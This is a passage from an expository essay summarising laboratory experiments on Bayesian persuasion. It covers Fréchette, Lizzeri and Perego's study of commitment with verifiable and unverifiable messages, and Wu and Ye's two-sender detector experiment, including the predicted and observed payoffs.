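The theory also assumes that senders know how to exploit commitment and that audiences recognise it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tests these assumptions in an experiment that varies the degree of commitment and whether messages are verifiable.

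Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2018) set out the design in a preliminary draft. There are two states, and the receiver has to guess which is true. The sender gets paid only if the receiver guesses "high", which she would not do without further information. Each round has three stages:

1. The sender publicly chooses the probability of each message in each state.
2. With a known probability, the sender learns the state and can secretly revise this choice.
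3. The receiver sees the original choice and one message, but not any revision, and makes a guess.

In the unverifiable treatments, the sender can report "high", report "low" or send no message in either state. In the verifiable treatments, he can only report the true state or send no message.

Commitment has opposite effects under these two rules. More commitment should lead to more information when the sender can lie, because he needs it to make some of his claims believable. If he can only prove or withhold, he needs commitment to hide some of the truth, so more of it should lead to less information. With full commitment, receivers should learn the same amount under both rules, for the same reason that the prosecutor gets 0.6 with or without evidence.

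The 2018 draft reports that senders and receivers both responded to commitment in the predicted direction. Senders revealed more in their public choice than in their secret revisions when messages were unverifiable, and less when messages were verifiable. Receivers paid more attention to messages when the sender was less likely to be able to revise. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that receivers needed stronger evidence before guessing "high", senders provided more information.

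Extra commitment increased the information conveyed in the unverifiable treatments and reduced it in the verifiable ones, but both effects were smaller than the theory predicts. Under full commitment, receivers learned much more when messages were verifiable, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this gap to a form of "commitment blindness" in some senders, who reveal too much when information is verifiable and too little when it is not.

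In the verifiable case, a sender with proof of good news has to withhold it, which is unnatural. According to Fréchette and colleagues, senders seemed to find it harder to hide good news strategically than to lie about bad news. Many senders also added noise that didn't benefit them. Receivers were too sceptical of unverifiable messages from senders with substantial commitment. These results suggest that debaters with solid proof may reveal more of it than the theory predicts, even if they could commit to concealing some.

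Simpler experiments come closer to the predictions. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports that in a 2017 experiment by Nguyen with one sender and one receiver, senders eventually chose the predicted option more than 60 percent of the time and receivers responded optimally more than 90 percent of the time.

Wu and Ye added a second sender. In their experiment, a computer draws a ball from a box of 3 red and 7 blue balls, and a receiver earns 50 points for guessing its colour correctly. Sender 1 earns 100 points if she guesses red. He chooses one of three detectors: one that always shows the true colour, one that gives no signal, and a noisy one that always signals "red" for a red ball but also does so for a blue ball 20 percent of the time. The detector sends its signal automatically, so the sender cannot change it.

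In the treatment with one sender, the noisy detector is best for the sender. It signals "red" 44 percent of the time, and after that signal the ball is red with probability 0.68. It gives him an expected payoff of 44 points, compared with 30 from the accurate detector.

In the other treatment, sender 2 sees the first detector and its signal, then chooses his own detector. He earns points if the receiver guesses blue, and his noisy detector is biased the other way, always identifying a blue ball but signaling "blue" for a red one 20 percent of the time. If sender 1 uses his noisy detector and gets "red", sender 2 does best by using his own noisy detector. The receiver should then guess red only when both signals are red, which happens 24 percent of the time. Sender 1 therefore does better with the accurate detector, which still gives him 30 points.

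Receivers' information improved significantly with two senders but stayed well below full revelation. Wu and Ye measure this information by the probability that a receiver could guess correctly from the signals she saw. Most of the improvement came from the second sender's signals, not from more accurate signals by the first. With one sender, behaviour was close to the theory, as senders strongly preferred the noisy detector and receivers followed the signals they saw. With two, sender 1 chose the noisy detector less often, but still more often than any other detector.

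This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the threat of a reply was weaker than the theory assumes. Second senders tended to give more accurate information when the first sender did, but often not the amount that was best for them, and receivers sometimes didn't respond optimally. If sender 2 gave no signal three times in ten and otherwise replied optimally, sender 1 would expect 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 24 = 30 points from the noisy detector, the same as from the accurate one. First senders in the experiment earned equal amounts from the two detectors.

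The computer enforced commitment in both experiments, so neither shows whether people would keep to a prepared strategy voluntarily. Wu and Ye's results do show that binding both parties isn't enough to produce full disclosure. The first party also has to expect a competent reply, and the audience has to understand it.
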